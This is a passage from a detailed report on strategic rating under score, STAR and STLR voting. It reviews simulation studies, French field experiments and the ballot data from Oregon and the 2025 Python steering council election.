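Some voters who dislike both finalists decline to choose between them. In *No Republican, No Vote*, Fisk (2021) studied Washington and California, where the top two candidates in the first round advance regardless of party, so both finalists can be Democrats. Fisk used national survey data from 2012 to 2016 and found that, among people who voted in other contests, those with no candidate of their own party in a congressional final were nearly 20 percentage points more likely to skip that race. Ten per cent of California's voters skipped the 2016 Senate race between two Democrats. People who skipped a race also saw more ideological distance between themselves and the candidates than those who voted in it.

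Under STAR, many such voters would probably have given both finalists 0 and so had no vote in the runoff. In a separate final, most of them did choose. This supports Burnett and Kogan's suspicion that voters who express no preference between two distant finalists often have one. The evidence is indirect, since lacking a candidate from one's own party is different from rating both finalists at the bottom.

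### A levelled runoff on the same ballot

Score Then Levelled Runoff (STLR), which Keith Edmonds of the Equal Vote Coalition proposed in July 2020, also changes the last step but keeps a single ballot. Electowiki's *STLR voting*, written partly by an account in Edmonds's name, describes the count. The two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, as in STAR. The counters then multiply each ballot's ratings of the two finalists by the number that raises the higher one to 5, and the finalist with the larger new total wins.

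A ballot with 5 and 4 stars for the finalists stays at 5 and 4, so it moves the margin by 1. A ballot with 2 and 1 is scaled up to 5 and 2.5, so it moves the margin by 2.5. Under STAR, each ballot would count as one full vote in the runoff. Edmonds wanted to preserve the preference strength that STAR's runoff discards. In the 51–49 example, the levelled totals are 449 for C and 255 for A, so C, the compromise candidate, wins.

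That brings back the reward for exaggeration. If 39 of A's 51 supporters lower their scores for C from 4 to 0, C falls behind B in the scoring round and A wins the runoff.

Voters also lose less by tying candidates at the top of the scale. In the earlier race with $\sigma_B = 0.6$ and $r_{AB} = 0.5$, a voter who gives A 5 stars and B 4 now casts only a fifth of a vote for A over B, so giving B the last star sacrifices very little. If a full vote is as likely to be decisive as under STAR, the gains from giving B 3, 4 and 5 stars are 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0. The voter should therefore give B 5 stars, rather than the 4 that would be best under STAR.

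Voters who tie candidates at the bottom lose as much influence in the runoff as before, because levelling turns ratings of 1 and 0 into 5 and 0. But a voter who rates A 5 and expects A and B to be the finalists now has a reason to lower B from 3 to 1, which doubles the ballot's weight in the runoff from two-fifths of a vote to four-fifths.

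## What simulations say about the gain from strategic rating

The races in the earlier sections show when exaggerating, tying or reversing ratings can help a voter, but not how often such races would occur. Very few public elections have used score or STAR ballots, so researchers have estimated the average gain from these strategies by simulating thousands of elections. In a simulation, the programmer knows exactly what every voter thinks of every candidate, which nobody knows about real voters. But the programmer also has to decide how the voters form their opinions, what they learn from polls and which strategies they try, and the results depend on all of these choices.

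### How a simulated election works

Wolk and colleagues build each election in six steps:

1. Generate the voters and the candidates.
2. Give each voter a valuation of each candidate.
3. Run a poll with random errors.
4. Fill in an honest ballot for everyone and find the winner.
5. Fill in the ballots again for voters who take the poll into account, and find the winner. Wolk and colleagues call this "viability-aware" voting.
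6. Give one group of voters a particular strategy, such as burying, and find the winner once more.

The first two steps make up the voter model. The oldest such model is impartial culture, in which every valuation is an independent random number. In a large electorate, this makes all the candidates almost equally popular and Condorcet cycles too common. In a spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a map of political issues, usually scattered in a bell curve, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them. This makes cycles too rare. Wolk and colleagues use a spatial model with clusters, in which voters form groups and may belong to different groups on different sets of issues. Ogren used the same model in *Candidate Incentive Distributions* and found cycles in fewer than 2 per cent of elections.

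In the poll, each voter approves the candidates who are at least 70 per cent of the way from the voter's average candidate to their favourite. The program then adds random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. (The paper's appendix measures the 70 per cent from the least liked candidate instead. A voter with values 5, 4 and 0 would approve the second candidate under that rule but not under the one in the main text.)

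Viability-aware voters use the poll to estimate each candidate's chance of winning. Under STAR, they then follow the balancing strategy described earlier. Under approval voting, they approve every candidate worth more to them than the expected value of the winner.

### How good the winners are

Voter Satisfaction Efficiency (VSE) compares the winner with the best available candidate and with one drawn at random:

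$$\text{VSE} = \frac{U_{\text{winner}} - U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $U$ is the sum of all voters' valuations of a candidate, averaged over the simulated elections. A rule that always elected the candidate with the highest sum would score 100 per cent, and one that picked a candidate at random would score 0.

If the stars in the twelve-voter election at the start of this report equal the voters' real valuations, total satisfaction is 49 for B, 30 for A, and 31.3 on average across the three candidates. Electing B then has a VSE of 100 per cent and electing A has a VSE of −8 per cent, so STAR, which elects A, does slightly worse here than choosing the winner at random. Judging methods by VSE therefore means accepting Smith's position, against Frohnmayer, that the candidate with the greatest total satisfaction is the right winner. STAR can still have a high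 average VSE if elections like this one are uncommon.

In 10,000 simulated elections with six candidates and 5,001 voters, STAR and Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE of the seven rules that Wolk and colleagues tested. Smith/Minimax is a Condorcet method, so it elects any candidate who beats every other one head to head. Plain score voting was not among the seven, so these results don't show what the runoff adds to it.

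Quinn's 2017 study included score voting. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Election Accuracy* calls it one of the most sophisticated and realistic studies of its kind. Quinn simulated each voting rule with electorates that were entirely honest, entirely strategic or mixed, and with electorates in which only the runner-up's supporters were strategic. Strategic voters usually gave the maximum score to one front-runner and the minimum to the other. The ranges below cover these scenarios.

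| Rule | Lowest VSE | Highest VSE |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 91% | 98% |
| Ranked Pairs (a Condorcet method) | 86% | 98% |
| Score voting | 84% | 96% |
| Approval voting | 89% | 95% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 79% | 92% |

Strategy lowered the performance of score voting by up to 12 points and that of STAR by up to 7. With honest voters, the runoff made little difference. The STAR figures are for versions with enough rating levels, and the approval figures leave out some extreme levels of strategy.

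Score voting's lowest figure is below approval voting's, which seems odd because the two should elect the same candidates if every voter exaggerates fully. The extra loss probably comes from electorates in which only some voters exaggerate, since an honest score ballot may put only one or two stars between the front-runners while an exaggerated one puts five. Approval ballots that separate the front-runners all do so by the same amount.

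Plurality voting scored only about 75 per cent, but its winners improved when voters were strategic. The Equal Vote Coalition points out that score voting, STAR and instant-runoff voting all elected better winners when everyone was honest. A rule can do this and still give each voter a reason to be dishonest, so the quality of the winners has to be measured separately from the incentive to be strategic.

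### What counts as honest in the simulations

*Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn 2017) gave results for five of the rules. Shentrup objected that approval voting did far worse with honest voters than with strategic ones, and that something seemed "drastically off" in the model. Part of the explanation is probably that Quinn defined honest voters as approving every candidate they valued above the average, which turned out to be a poor way to vote in the clustered model.

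Ogren later worked out a better cutoff for voters who know nothing about the polls and approve everyone above some threshold. On a scale where the average candidate is 0 and the voter's favourite is 1, Ogren found that the best threshold for one voter when everyone else uses it too is about 0.5 for approval voting and about 0.35 when the two most approved candidates go to a runoff. These figures come from simulations with five candidates and 31 voters, and random noise makes them accurate to only one significant figure.

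Suppose a voter values five candidates at 10, 7, 5, 3 and 0. The average is 5, so a threshold of 0.5 means approving candidates worth at least 7.5, which is only the favourite. A threshold of 0.35 lowers the cutoff to 6.75, which adds the second choice. The difference is probably because Ogren's voters rank the candidates separately for the runoff, so they can approve their second choice without giving up their vote between that candidate and the favourite. Ogren also found that the threshold matters much more without a runoff.

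The best threshold depends on the voter model. In a clustered electorate, voters who like a candidate have weak evidence that many others do too, so their favourites are more likely than average to win and they can approve fewer candidates. Under impartial culture there is no such link, and in a large electorate the best ballot approves every candidate above the average, as Quinn's honest voters did. Ogren's later simulations and those of Wolk and colleagues both use a threshold of 0.4 for honest approval ballots, with or without a runoff.

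Ogren's honest STAR ballots also differ slightly from the proportional rule. A voter who values one candidate at 5 and two others at 0 would score them 5-0-0 under the proportional rule, but Ogren's program sets the bottom of the scale lower for such a voter, who then scores them 5-1-1. Because influence is measured against the honest ballot, part of the apparent gain from strategy can come from how Ogren defined an honest ballot.

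### The gain to the voter who changes the result

The second measure in Wolk and colleagues, Pivotal Voter Strategic Incentive (PVSI), looks at a group that adopts a strategy. The program changes the group's ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who has the most to gain, and stops as soon as the winner changes. It then asks how much better or worse the new winner is for the voter whose ballot made the difference:

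$$\text{PVSI} = \text{average of } \frac{u(\text{new winner}) - u(\text{old winner})}{u(\text{favourite}) - u(\text{average candidate})}$$

Here $u$ is the pivotal voter's valuation. Elections in which the winner never changes count as 0. A PVSI of 100 per cent would mean that the strategy always replaced an average candidate with the pivotal voter's favourite.

In the 55–45 example of one-sided strategy, B's supporters valued B at 5, A at 3 and C at 0, and score voting elected B once seven of them had lowered A to 0. The seventh voter gained 2 points and values B 2.33 points above the average candidate, so this election counts as 2/2.33, or 86 per cent, in the average. Under STAR the same strategy never changes the winner, so the election counts as 0.

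A strategy can also have a negative PVSI. In the burying example, A's 35 supporters valued A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, and planned to vote 5-0-1 to get C into the runoff instead of B. When C's supporters gave B 4 stars, the first 30 buriers changed nothing. The 31st put C into the runoff in place of A, and C beat B. That voter lost 3 points, a PVSI of −129 per cent.

Wolk and colleagues ran 10,000 elections with six candidates and 101 voters. The most rewarding strategy they found under each rule was:

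| Rule | Most rewarding strategy | PVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Voting for the better front-runner instead of the favourite | 14% |
| Approval voting | Setting the approval threshold between the two most popular candidates | 10% |
| Approval voting with a runoff | The same | 3% |
| Instant-runoff voting | Ranking the better front-runner above the favourite | 3% |
| STAR | Raising scores without changing the order of preference | 2% |
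| Smith/Minimax | None of the strategies paid | – |

An average gain of 2 per cent could come from an 86 per cent gain in one election out of 43 and no effect in the rest, or from larger gains partly offset by losses.

Under STAR, the "inclusive" polarized ballot and honest inflation both produced small gains. The polarized ballot ties every candidate on the voter's side, so its small gain suggests that ties at the top did not hurt these voters much on average. Favourite betrayal, burying and bullet voting all produced clear average losses.

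These figures measure only part of the gain from dishonest ratings. Wolk and colleagues compared each of these strategies with honest voting or viability-aware voting, whichever had done better in an earlier test. Honest voting did better only under instant-runoff voting and Smith/Minimax. For STAR, they were therefore comparing against voters who already exaggerated in response to the polls, so the 2 per cent is the additional gain for a group that exaggerates more. The same is true of the 10 per cent for approval voting.

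The sign of the PVSI for favourite betrayal does not show whether a rule ever rewards betrayal. Under approval voting, a voter never needs to leave out their favourite, yet betrayal had a PVSI of 9.8 per cent in the simulations, almost as high as the 10.1 per cent for the best strategy. Both strategies approve the better front-runner and leave out the worse one, which produces nearly all the gain. Leaving out the favourite as well rarely matters, because the favourite seldom has a chance of winning.

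### Strategies chosen in advance

In the STAR simulations, the voters who betrayed their favourite were those who preferred the runner-up to the winner. They put the front-runner on their side above their true favourite without checking the two conditions that made betrayal help in the earlier examples, that the worst candidate was sure to reach the runoff and that the second choice would do better there than the favourite. Voters who buried didn't check whether their favourite was safe either. The results are good evidence that habitual betrayal and burying are bad ideas under STAR, but they don't show how well a voter would do by using either strategy only in the right circumstances.

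The comparison with bullet voting is less fair because the program chose the voters differently. For the other strategies, it picked the group with the most to gain. For bullet voting, it picked two candidates at random and used everyone who preferred the first to the second. Wolk and colleagues reasoned that any faction might bullet vote, so choosing only the one that would benefit could be unrealistic. A group chosen for how much it could gain might lose less from bullet voting, or even benefit, since giving a second choice no stars can be the best ballot when that candidate is their favourite's main rival for a runoff place.

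The same problem can make a rule seem to resist strategy when the simulated voters used a poor strategy. Under instant-runoff voting, the viability-aware strategy did worse than honesty, but a targeted strategy, favourite betrayal, gained 3 per cent. According to the Equal Vote Coalition, strategy in Quinn's 2017 study worked about three times as often as it backfired under instant runoff, 18 times as often under plurality, and about equally often under STAR. Those ratios leave out the size of the gains and losses, and a strategy that works as often as it backfires is still worth using if its gains are larger than its losses.

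The simulations also differ in the polls they assume voters see. Wolk and colleagues gave voters under every rule the results of an approval poll. Ogren gave STAR voters a poll of honest star ratings and doubled the polling error to 10 points. Ogren also tested the approval polls used for three other rules and found that the strategies worked best when the people polled approved any candidate at least a tenth of the way from the average to their favourite. Wolk and colleagues had set that threshold at seven-tenths.

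Wolk and colleagues tested their assumptions by running further sets of 4,000 elections with impartial culture, with spatial models of two and three dimensions, with 3, 9 and 12 candidates, with perfectly accurate polls, and with polls in which almost everyone approved a single candidate. They describe the results as broadly similar throughout, and found minimal differences in VSE between 101 and 5,001 voters. This is reassuring about the voter models and the polls. But every run used the same list of strategies, and the other side never responded to a group's strategy with one of its own.

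Wolk and Quinn, two of the paper's three authors, have ties to the campaign for STAR. The conflict-of-interest statement includes Wolk's position as director of the Equal Vote Coalition but not the fact that Quinn joined its board in 2020. In 2017 Quinn was vice chair of the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. Quinn's early simulations came before serious campaigning for STAR, and Wolk and colleagues write that Quinn had hoped the simulations would favour median rules such as majority judgment. They have published their code, so anyone who distrusts their choice of strategies can add others.

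### The influence of a single ballot

PVSI asks what happens when part of a faction changes its ballots. Ogren's measure, the Expected Strategic Influence Factor, concerns one voter acting alone. It compares a strategic ballot with the voter's usual one, and measures each against staying at home:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{E[u \mid \text{strategic ballot}] - E[u \mid \text{abstaining}]}{E[u \mid \text{usual ballot}] - E[u \mid \text{abstaining}]}$$

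$E[u]$ is the voter's expected valuation of the winner. An influence of 1 means the strategic ballot is as effective as the usual one, 1.5 means it is 50% more effective, and 0 means it achieves nothing on average.

The expected gains worked out earlier are gains over abstaining, so dividing a strategic ballot's gain by the honest ballot's gives its influence. Under score voting, when a tie between B and C was twice as likely as one between A and B, the voter with values 5, 3 and 0 gained 22 from the honest ballot and 30 from 5-5-0, an influence of 1.36. In the STAR race where A was certain of a runoff place and B and C were level for the other, the gains were 2.8 for the honest ballot, 3.4 for 5-4-0 and 3.0 for 5-5-0. Those figures leave out the possible runoff between A and C, which adds 2.5 to each, so the influence is 5.9 ÷ 5.3 = 1.11 for 5-4-0 and 1.04 for 5-5-0. These are single races,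 and an average over many would be different.

Ogren mainly used the measure to tune the strategies of the simulated voters, including the weight $q$ in the STAR formula. The earlier finding that $q$ hardly matters comes from comparing only ballots produced by that formula, so a quite different way of voting might still do better.

### Smith's simulations

Smith has long used a measure called Bayesian regret, the average loss of satisfaction compared with electing the best candidate. Kearns (2017) opened a discussion of Quinn's results, *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, in which Steve Cobb explained that VSE is the same quantity with the sign reversed and the scale normalised. Differences between Smith's results and Quinn's therefore come from the simulated voters, and Quinn said in the discussion that the newer study had a more realistic range of voting scenarios.

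In Smith's simulations, a separate runoff improves on plain score voting only when more than about 75 per cent of voters are strategic. The runoff made the results much worse when all voters were honest and only a little better when all were strategic. Smith doubts that so many real voters are strategic and therefore prefers plain score voting. Smith also argues that STAR should do as well as a separate runoff if everyone is honest and worse if voters are strategic, so any simulation in which STAR does better than a separate runoff must be wrong.

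Quinn finds the opposite for honest voters, with 98 per cent for the best version of STAR and 96 per cent for score voting. Stretching every voter's valuations to the same scale hides how much each voter cares, so the candidate with the highest honest total doesn't always give voters the greatest total satisfaction, and a runoff can correct that error. Whether the runoff corrects more errors than it introduces depends on the voter model, and the published figures don't show which model is closer to real elections.

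Estimates of how many voters are strategic differ widely too. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* cites research that put the share at about 35 per cent in Britain and between 63 and 85 per cent in Japan. Both countries use choose-one ballots. Ogren found almost no comparable research on approval voting or STAR outside the laboratory.

Smith also doubts the simulations that include one-sided strategy, the case where the runoff should help most. Smith's own test of one-sided strategy, in *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters*, did not include STAR.

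### Coalitions with perfect information

Other researchers, without a stake in STAR, have asked how often a group of voters could change the result if it knew every ballot and coordinated perfectly. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), which predates STAR, simulated eight rules with three ways of generating voters and counted the elections in which no group could gain by voting dishonestly. Instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable. The four most vulnerable were score voting, approval voting and two ranked methods.

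*On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012) found a similar result outside politics, among telecommunications companies that vote on which path a connection should take through their networks. Score voting maximises the companies' joint income if they report their costs truthfully. But in some configurations it was open to manipulation nearly 100 per cent of the time, compared with as little as 20 per cent for an elimination method similar to instant-runoff voting. When voters were honest, the elimination method produced only about 5 per cent less income than score voting.

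The newest comparison of this kind, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026), covers ranked methods but not approval voting, score voting, majority judgment or STAR. It uses a model in which some share of voters have the same ranking and everyone else ranks at random. In a large electorate, each rule has a critical share below which manipulation is almost always possible and above which it almost never is. With four candidates, the critical share is 20 per cent for plurality and about 6 per cent for plurality with a runoff, so adding a runoff makes plurality much harder to manipulate.

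Earlier simulations used the same two collections of data as Durand. One holds the ballots of 162 American ranked-choice elections, which the simulations converted into ratings, and the other holds Netflix users' ratings of films. In both, a coalition could change the result under STAR, score voting and approval voting more often than under any Condorcet method.

In a simpler test, everyone who preferred some challenger to the winner gave that challenger the top rating and all the others the bottom one. Under STAR this never worked in the American elections, but it worked in 80 per cent of the Netflix cases.

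Tied ratings probably explain much of the difference. The converted American ballots used a continuous scale, so honest voters almost never tied the finalists and nearly all their votes counted in the runoff. The Netflix ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, so many honest users tied the two films and abstained in the runoff. The simulations also gave users who tied two films a tiny random preference between them, which put about half of them on the challenger's side. The 80 per cent figure is therefore too high for real elections, but it illustrates how much STAR's protection against exaggeration depends on honest voters giving the finalists different scores.

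### How many honest votes a dishonest one is worth

In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) sort measures of manipulability into three groups, which cover the obstacles to manipulation (such as the difficulty of finding a successful ballot), how much a voter gains, and how often manipulation is possible. PVSI and Ogren's influence factor measure gain, and the coalition studies measure frequency. Averaging either gain or frequency requires assumptions about how voters' preferences are distributed.

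Berker and colleagues propose a measure that needs no such assumptions. It is the number of extra copies of their honest ballot that a voter would need, in the worst case, to get a result at least as good as their best dishonest ballot would give them. For the Borda count, which awards points by rank, this is the number of candidates minus two, however many people vote. For plurality it is about half the electorate, and for instant-runoff voting it is one less than the whole electorate.

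They cover only ranked ballots, but the idea is easy to apply to the earlier examples. Under score voting, a voter with an honest 5-3-0 ballot can add 3 stars to A's lead over B by lowering B to 0. Each extra honest ballot adds 2, so two are always enough to match the exaggeration. A voter with an honest 5-4-0 ballot would need four. As with the Borda count, these numbers do not depend on the size of the electorate. But if a voter slightly prefers A and rounds to an honest 5-5-0, no number of extra honest ballots can help A against B.

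In Smith's 15-ballot STAR example, a sixteenth voter could stop H only by rating the second choice S above the favourite F. If another voter with the same opinions joins and both honestly vote 5-4-0, S gets 44 stars and H gets 43, so F and S reach the runoff. F wins it 10 to 7, a better result for the sixteenth voter than betraying F could achieve.

In a large electorate the exchange rate can be far worse. Suppose H is 10,000 stars ahead of both F and S and would beat F by 3,000 votes but lose to S, and F leads S by only two stars. One voter can defeat H by betraying F, which puts S into the runoff. Without betrayal, defeating H would take about 2,500 extra honest ballots. STAR would therefore score badly on a worst-case measure, even if a race this close between F and S almost never happened.

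## How people rate candidates in experiments and elections

A voter who gives A 5 stars and everyone else 0 may like only A, or may quite like B but want to keep B out of the runoff. Their ballots would be identical, so the number of such ballots can't be used to tell how many people exaggerated. Moderate ratings can also mislead, since a voter who values B at 1 may give B 4 stars.

To tell honest ratings from strategic ones, researchers need information beyond the ballots. Experimenters can pay each participant according to which candidate wins, so they know how much each candidate is worth to each voter. Pollsters can ask people about the candidates separately from the ballot, although people may answer strategically there too. Researchers can also give similar groups of voters different scales. A fully strategic score voter in a large election uses only the ends of the scale, so that voter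 would give the same candidates the top and bottom ratings whether the scale runs to 3 or 5, or starts at 0 or −1. If the pattern of ratings changes with the scale, many voters are not maximising their influence.

### French voters in 2012

During the first round of the French presidential election on 22 April 2012, researchers invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to vote again under other rules, and 2,340 accepted. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013), the first report on the experiment, compared score voting with France's two-round system. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) examined how the voters used the ratings.

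Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates, and the score ballot's scale varied by town. The researchers asked people to treat the exercise as a real election and deliberately did not ask for their true opinions, so both ballots record votes that could be strategic.

| Town | Scale | Lowest ratings | Middle ratings | Highest ratings | Ballots that contradict the voter's approvals |
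|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Étienne | 0 to 2 | 61% | 22% | 17% | 3.8% |
| Louvigny | −1 to 1 | 39% | 40% | 21% | 3.4% |
| Strasbourg | 0 to 20, grouped as 0–6, 7–13 and 14–20 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 8.9% |

In Saint-Étienne, voters gave the middle rating more often than the highest. If everyone had voted strategically, no one would have given the middle rating on either of the two short scales.

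The approval ballots allow a second check for strategic voting. A strategic voter has no reason to treat the two ballots differently, so they should give every approved candidate the highest rating and every other candidate the lowest. But on the 0–2 scale, 53 per cent of voters gave at least one approved candidate a 1 and none a 0. Few people scored an unapproved candidate above an approved one. Such contradictions were more common on the 21-step scale, where they were mostly slight, and participants complained that grading so finely was hard.

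On that long scale, people rarely gave the top ratings. Only 2.9 per cent of all ratings were 20s. Each ballot had ten candidates, so at most 29 per cent of ballots can have contained a 20. Ratings of 18, 19 and 20 together made up 5.7 per cent, so at least 43 per cent of voters gave nobody more than 17. This is partly because French schools mark pupils out of 20, with 10 often the pass mark. About two-thirds of the ratings were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine steps would have suited most voters better than 21.

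### A scale that starts below zero

Changing the scale from 0–2 to −1–1 subtracts one from every rating and leaves the gaps between candidates unchanged, so it should not affect a voter who is calculating, but it affected the French voters a great deal. Louvigny used the −1–1 scale, and after Baujard and colleagues added one to its ratings to make the scales comparable, the average rating was 0.82 there and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne.

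Some of that difference is an artefact of counting unmarked candidates as 0, which is the bottom of one scale and the middle of the other. But counting blanks as 0 cannot explain why some candidates also got a much higher share of top ratings on the −1–1 scale. The Green candidate, Eva Joly, got the highest rating from 8 per cent of voters on the 0–2 scale and from 20 per cent on the −1–1 scale. People seem to have felt that a candidate they supported at all deserved a positive number, and the −1–1 scale has only one. They were also reluctant to give a negative rating to candidates they merely did not support.

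They had no such reluctance about Marine Le Pen and Nicolas Sarkozy, whose ratings hardly changed. Le Pen therefore fell from fifth place to eighth, behind three minor candidates, although she received more top ratings than any of them. François Hollande came first on every scale.

Comparisons between towns are not very reliable because the electorates differed and conservative voters were less willing to take part. To correct for this, the researchers took the 1,294 participants who gave a usable answer about their official vote and weighted them to match the national result. In Strasbourg, each Le Pen voter counted as 4.67 people and each Joly voter as 0.29, so a few ballots made up much of the weighted sample.

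### A randomised test in 2017

*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) reports on a better-designed experiment at the next presidential election. It covered 1,677 people at four polling stations, a little over half of those who voted there. This time the researchers randomly assigned different scales within the same town, and blanks always counted as the lowest rating.

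The effect of negative numbers persisted. In Strasbourg, all six minor candidates scored significantly higher on the −1–1 scale (again after adding one to its scores) than on the 0–2 scale, while Le Pen's score did not change significantly. Jacques Cheminade, the least popular of the eleven candidates, scored 0.14 on the 0–2 scale and 0.37 on the −1–1 scale. Since blanks could no longer produce this result, voters must have deliberately marked a 0 to avoid giving him a −1.

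In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, 350 people used a scale of 0 to 3 and 311 used the 0–5 scale that STAR uses.

| What voters did | Scale of 0–3 | Scale of 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the lowest and highest ratings | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Did so for the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used both ends of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gave a middle rating to Emmanuel Macron after approving him | 44% | 73% |
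| Gave a middle rating to Macron after not approving him | 40% | 45% |

Very few people cast the ballot that theory recommends for score voting, and fewer did so on the longer scale. The drop helps us estimate how many of these ballots were strategic. Under the proportional rule for honest ratings, opinions in the bottom sixth of a voter's range round to 0 on the 0–3 scale, but only those in the bottom tenth do on the 0–5 scale. Honest voters with strong views will therefore cast more ballots of only 0s and 3s than of only 0s and 5s, whereas strategic voters would use only the ends of either scale. If strategic voters behaved the same way on both scales, they made up at most about 4.5 per cent of the sample (14 of 311 people), allowing for chance variation. This estimate covers only full exaggeration, so it does not include a voter who raised a compromise candidate from 2 to 4.

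The ratings for Macron are better evidence of whether voters were strategic than those for Le Pen. Only 7 per cent of the people who did not approve Le Pen gave her a middle rating on the 0–5 scale, and nearly all the rest gave her 0. Honest and strategic opponents would both give her 0, so her ratings don't distinguish between them. Macron was one of the four front-runners in a close race, so a strategic voter should have rated him 0 or 5. Judging from the approval shares, roughly three in five voters in Hérouville gave him a rating in between.

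The most common departure from the proportional rule was the opposite of exaggeration. On the 0–5 scale, 35 per cent of voters did not use the full range, nearly eight times as many as used only 0 and 5. Almost everyone gave some candidates a 0, so these voters left out the 5. Baujard and colleagues think these voters rated candidates on absolute merit, as described in the first section, by judging how well each one matched their own ideas, and felt that nobody on the list deserved full marks.

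The title calls this effect regrettable because, under plain score voting, voters who hold back have less influence than voters who don't. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads a French association that campaigns for score voting, does not mind. Baujard and colleagues quote Spinelli describing such voters as "abstaining just a bit" and leaving more of the decision to others. But Spinelli concedes that people may confuse voting with marking schoolwork, and voters who make that mistake haven't chosen to abstain.

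STAR would restore part of their influence, because a 3-2-0 ballot counts as fully in the runoff as a 5-3-0 ballot.

The experiment also slightly supports Quinn's suggestion that polarising candidates have supporters who exaggerate more. On the 0–5 scale, 59 per cent of the people who approved Le Pen gave her a middle rating, compared with 73 per cent for Macron, 66 per cent for Jean-Luc Mélenchon and 63 per cent for Benoît Hamon. This evidence is weak, because only about 40 people on that scale approved Le Pen and her figure is four points below Hamon's. Quinn's claim is also about how a radical's followers rate other candidates, which these percentages don't measure.

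### Preferences assigned in the laboratory

Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, ran laboratory experiments on single-round plurality voting, approval voting, a two-round system and the single transferable vote, which uses ranked ballots. They assigned each participant single-peaked preferences, meaning that the participant had an ideal point on a line and liked candidates less the further they were from it. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual ballots very well under plurality and approval voting. It predicted them badly under the two-round system, where people seemed to follow simple rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote, they mostly ranked the candidates honestly.

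Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically as long as the calculation isn't too hard. Consistent with this, people in Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment cast extreme votes wherever the best strategy was easy to see.

Neither experiment included score voting or STAR, so applying the conclusion to these methods is guesswork. The best strategy under score voting is no harder to work out than the approval strategy that participants found. The best strategy under STAR also depends on how the possible runoffs would go, as it does in the two-round system. If the conclusion does carry over, voters under STAR may fall back on a rule of thumb such as "separate everyone I can tell apart", which does almost as well as the best strategy in most of the races worked out earlier.

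In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues (2016) tested score voting in the laboratory, using payments to assign preferences, and compared the results with the 2012 field experiment. Laboratory participants used the different scales in similar ways, but voters at the polling stations did not. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that people interpret the numbers differently, especially negative ones, when they are grading real candidates. Giving a real politician a −1 is a rebuke, not just a strategic move to get a larger payment, and many people won't rebuke somebody they have barely heard of.

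Laboratory results apply to politics only to a limited extent. Paying participants removes the uncertainty about what they want, but it also removes their feelings about the candidates, which evidently drive much of how people use a rating scale.

### STAR in Oregon

Voters rejected measures to adopt STAR in Lane County, Oregon, in 2018, with 47.6 per cent in favour, in Eugene in May 2024 by a wider margin, and in Oakridge in November 2024, with 46 per cent in favour. STAR's record therefore comes from parties and associations, whose elections usually have few voters, few polls and little campaigning. Multnomah County's Democrats adopted it for internal elections in 2019, and the Democratic Party of Oregon used it in 2020 to choose delegates to the national convention. The Libertarian Party of Oregon authorised it for internal elections from 2023. Shortly before the 2025 Python election,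 Tim knew of no substantial public collection of real STAR ballots.

The STAR Voting campaign says that across thousands of elections and polls, the vast majority of voters score several candidates, but it gives no figures. It describes one election in some detail, the Independent Party of Oregon's 2020 primary, and that example fits the claim poorly.

In each of the primary's three races, a single Republican faced several Democrats or Progressives. Close to half the voters leaned Republican, judging by their first choices. The campaign says that many of these voters gave 5 to the Republican and 0 to everyone else, but it doesn't give a figure. Voters on the left mostly rated several candidates. If 48 per cent of voters leaned Republican and two-thirds of those rated nobody else, 32 per cent of all ballots would be bullet votes even with none from the left. That equals the typical rate in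 ranked-choice elections that the campaign cites from FairVote. The campaign says only that many ranked-choice elections have had higher rates than this primary did.

Bullet voting can be honest, as the campaign points out, and a Republican voter facing a list of Democrats might well do it honestly. But it would be surprising if most of these voters had no preference between a moderate Democrat and a Progressive. If the finalists had been two candidates from the left, these voters' ballots would have counted for neither in the runoff.

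In all three races, the candidate with the most stars also beat every rival head to head and won the runoff.

### The Python election of 2025

The best ballot-level evidence on STAR comes from a much smaller electorate, the core developers of the Python programming language. They elect a five-member steering council each year, and in 2025 they switched from approval voting to STAR. Their reasons included more expressive ballots and more resistance to strategy, according to the STAR Voting campaign. *PEP 8107* (Durbin, 2025) gives the official result, in which 74 of 106 eligible voters chose among six candidates. Tim, the programmer who had planned to give all six a different score, analysed the anonymised ballots in the forum thread *Analyzing the 2025 SC election*.

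The council used Bloc STAR, the multi-winner version, which fills one seat at a time with an ordinary STAR count. The loser of each runoff rejoins the remaining candidates for the next round.

| Seat | Votes for the winner | Votes for the loser | No preference | Share of ballots with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 19 | 19 | 26% |
| 2 | 34 | 29 | 11 | 15% |
| 3 | 38 | 25 | 11 | 15% |
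| 4 | 36 | 33 | 5 | 7% |
| 5 | 34 | 26 | 14 | 19% |

The finalist with more stars won every time, as in the Oregon primary. The abstentions are very unlikely to have changed who sat on the council, because the loser of the last runoff would have needed the votes of at least 12 of the 14 people who abstained.

Most of the abstentions in the first runoff came from voters who were happy with both finalists. Only five voters gave the eventual winner fewer than 3 stars, so at least 14 of the 19 tied ballots gave both finalists 3 or more.

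The thread also reports how many ballots rated each candidate above each other candidate, which gives the number of ties for all 15 pairs. Ties range from 5 to 26 ballots per pair and average 19 per cent of ballots. As a rough benchmark, two candidates would tie on about 20 per cent of ballots if every rating were drawn at random from the election's overall mix of stars. By this measure, there is little sign that voters were trying to avoid ties.

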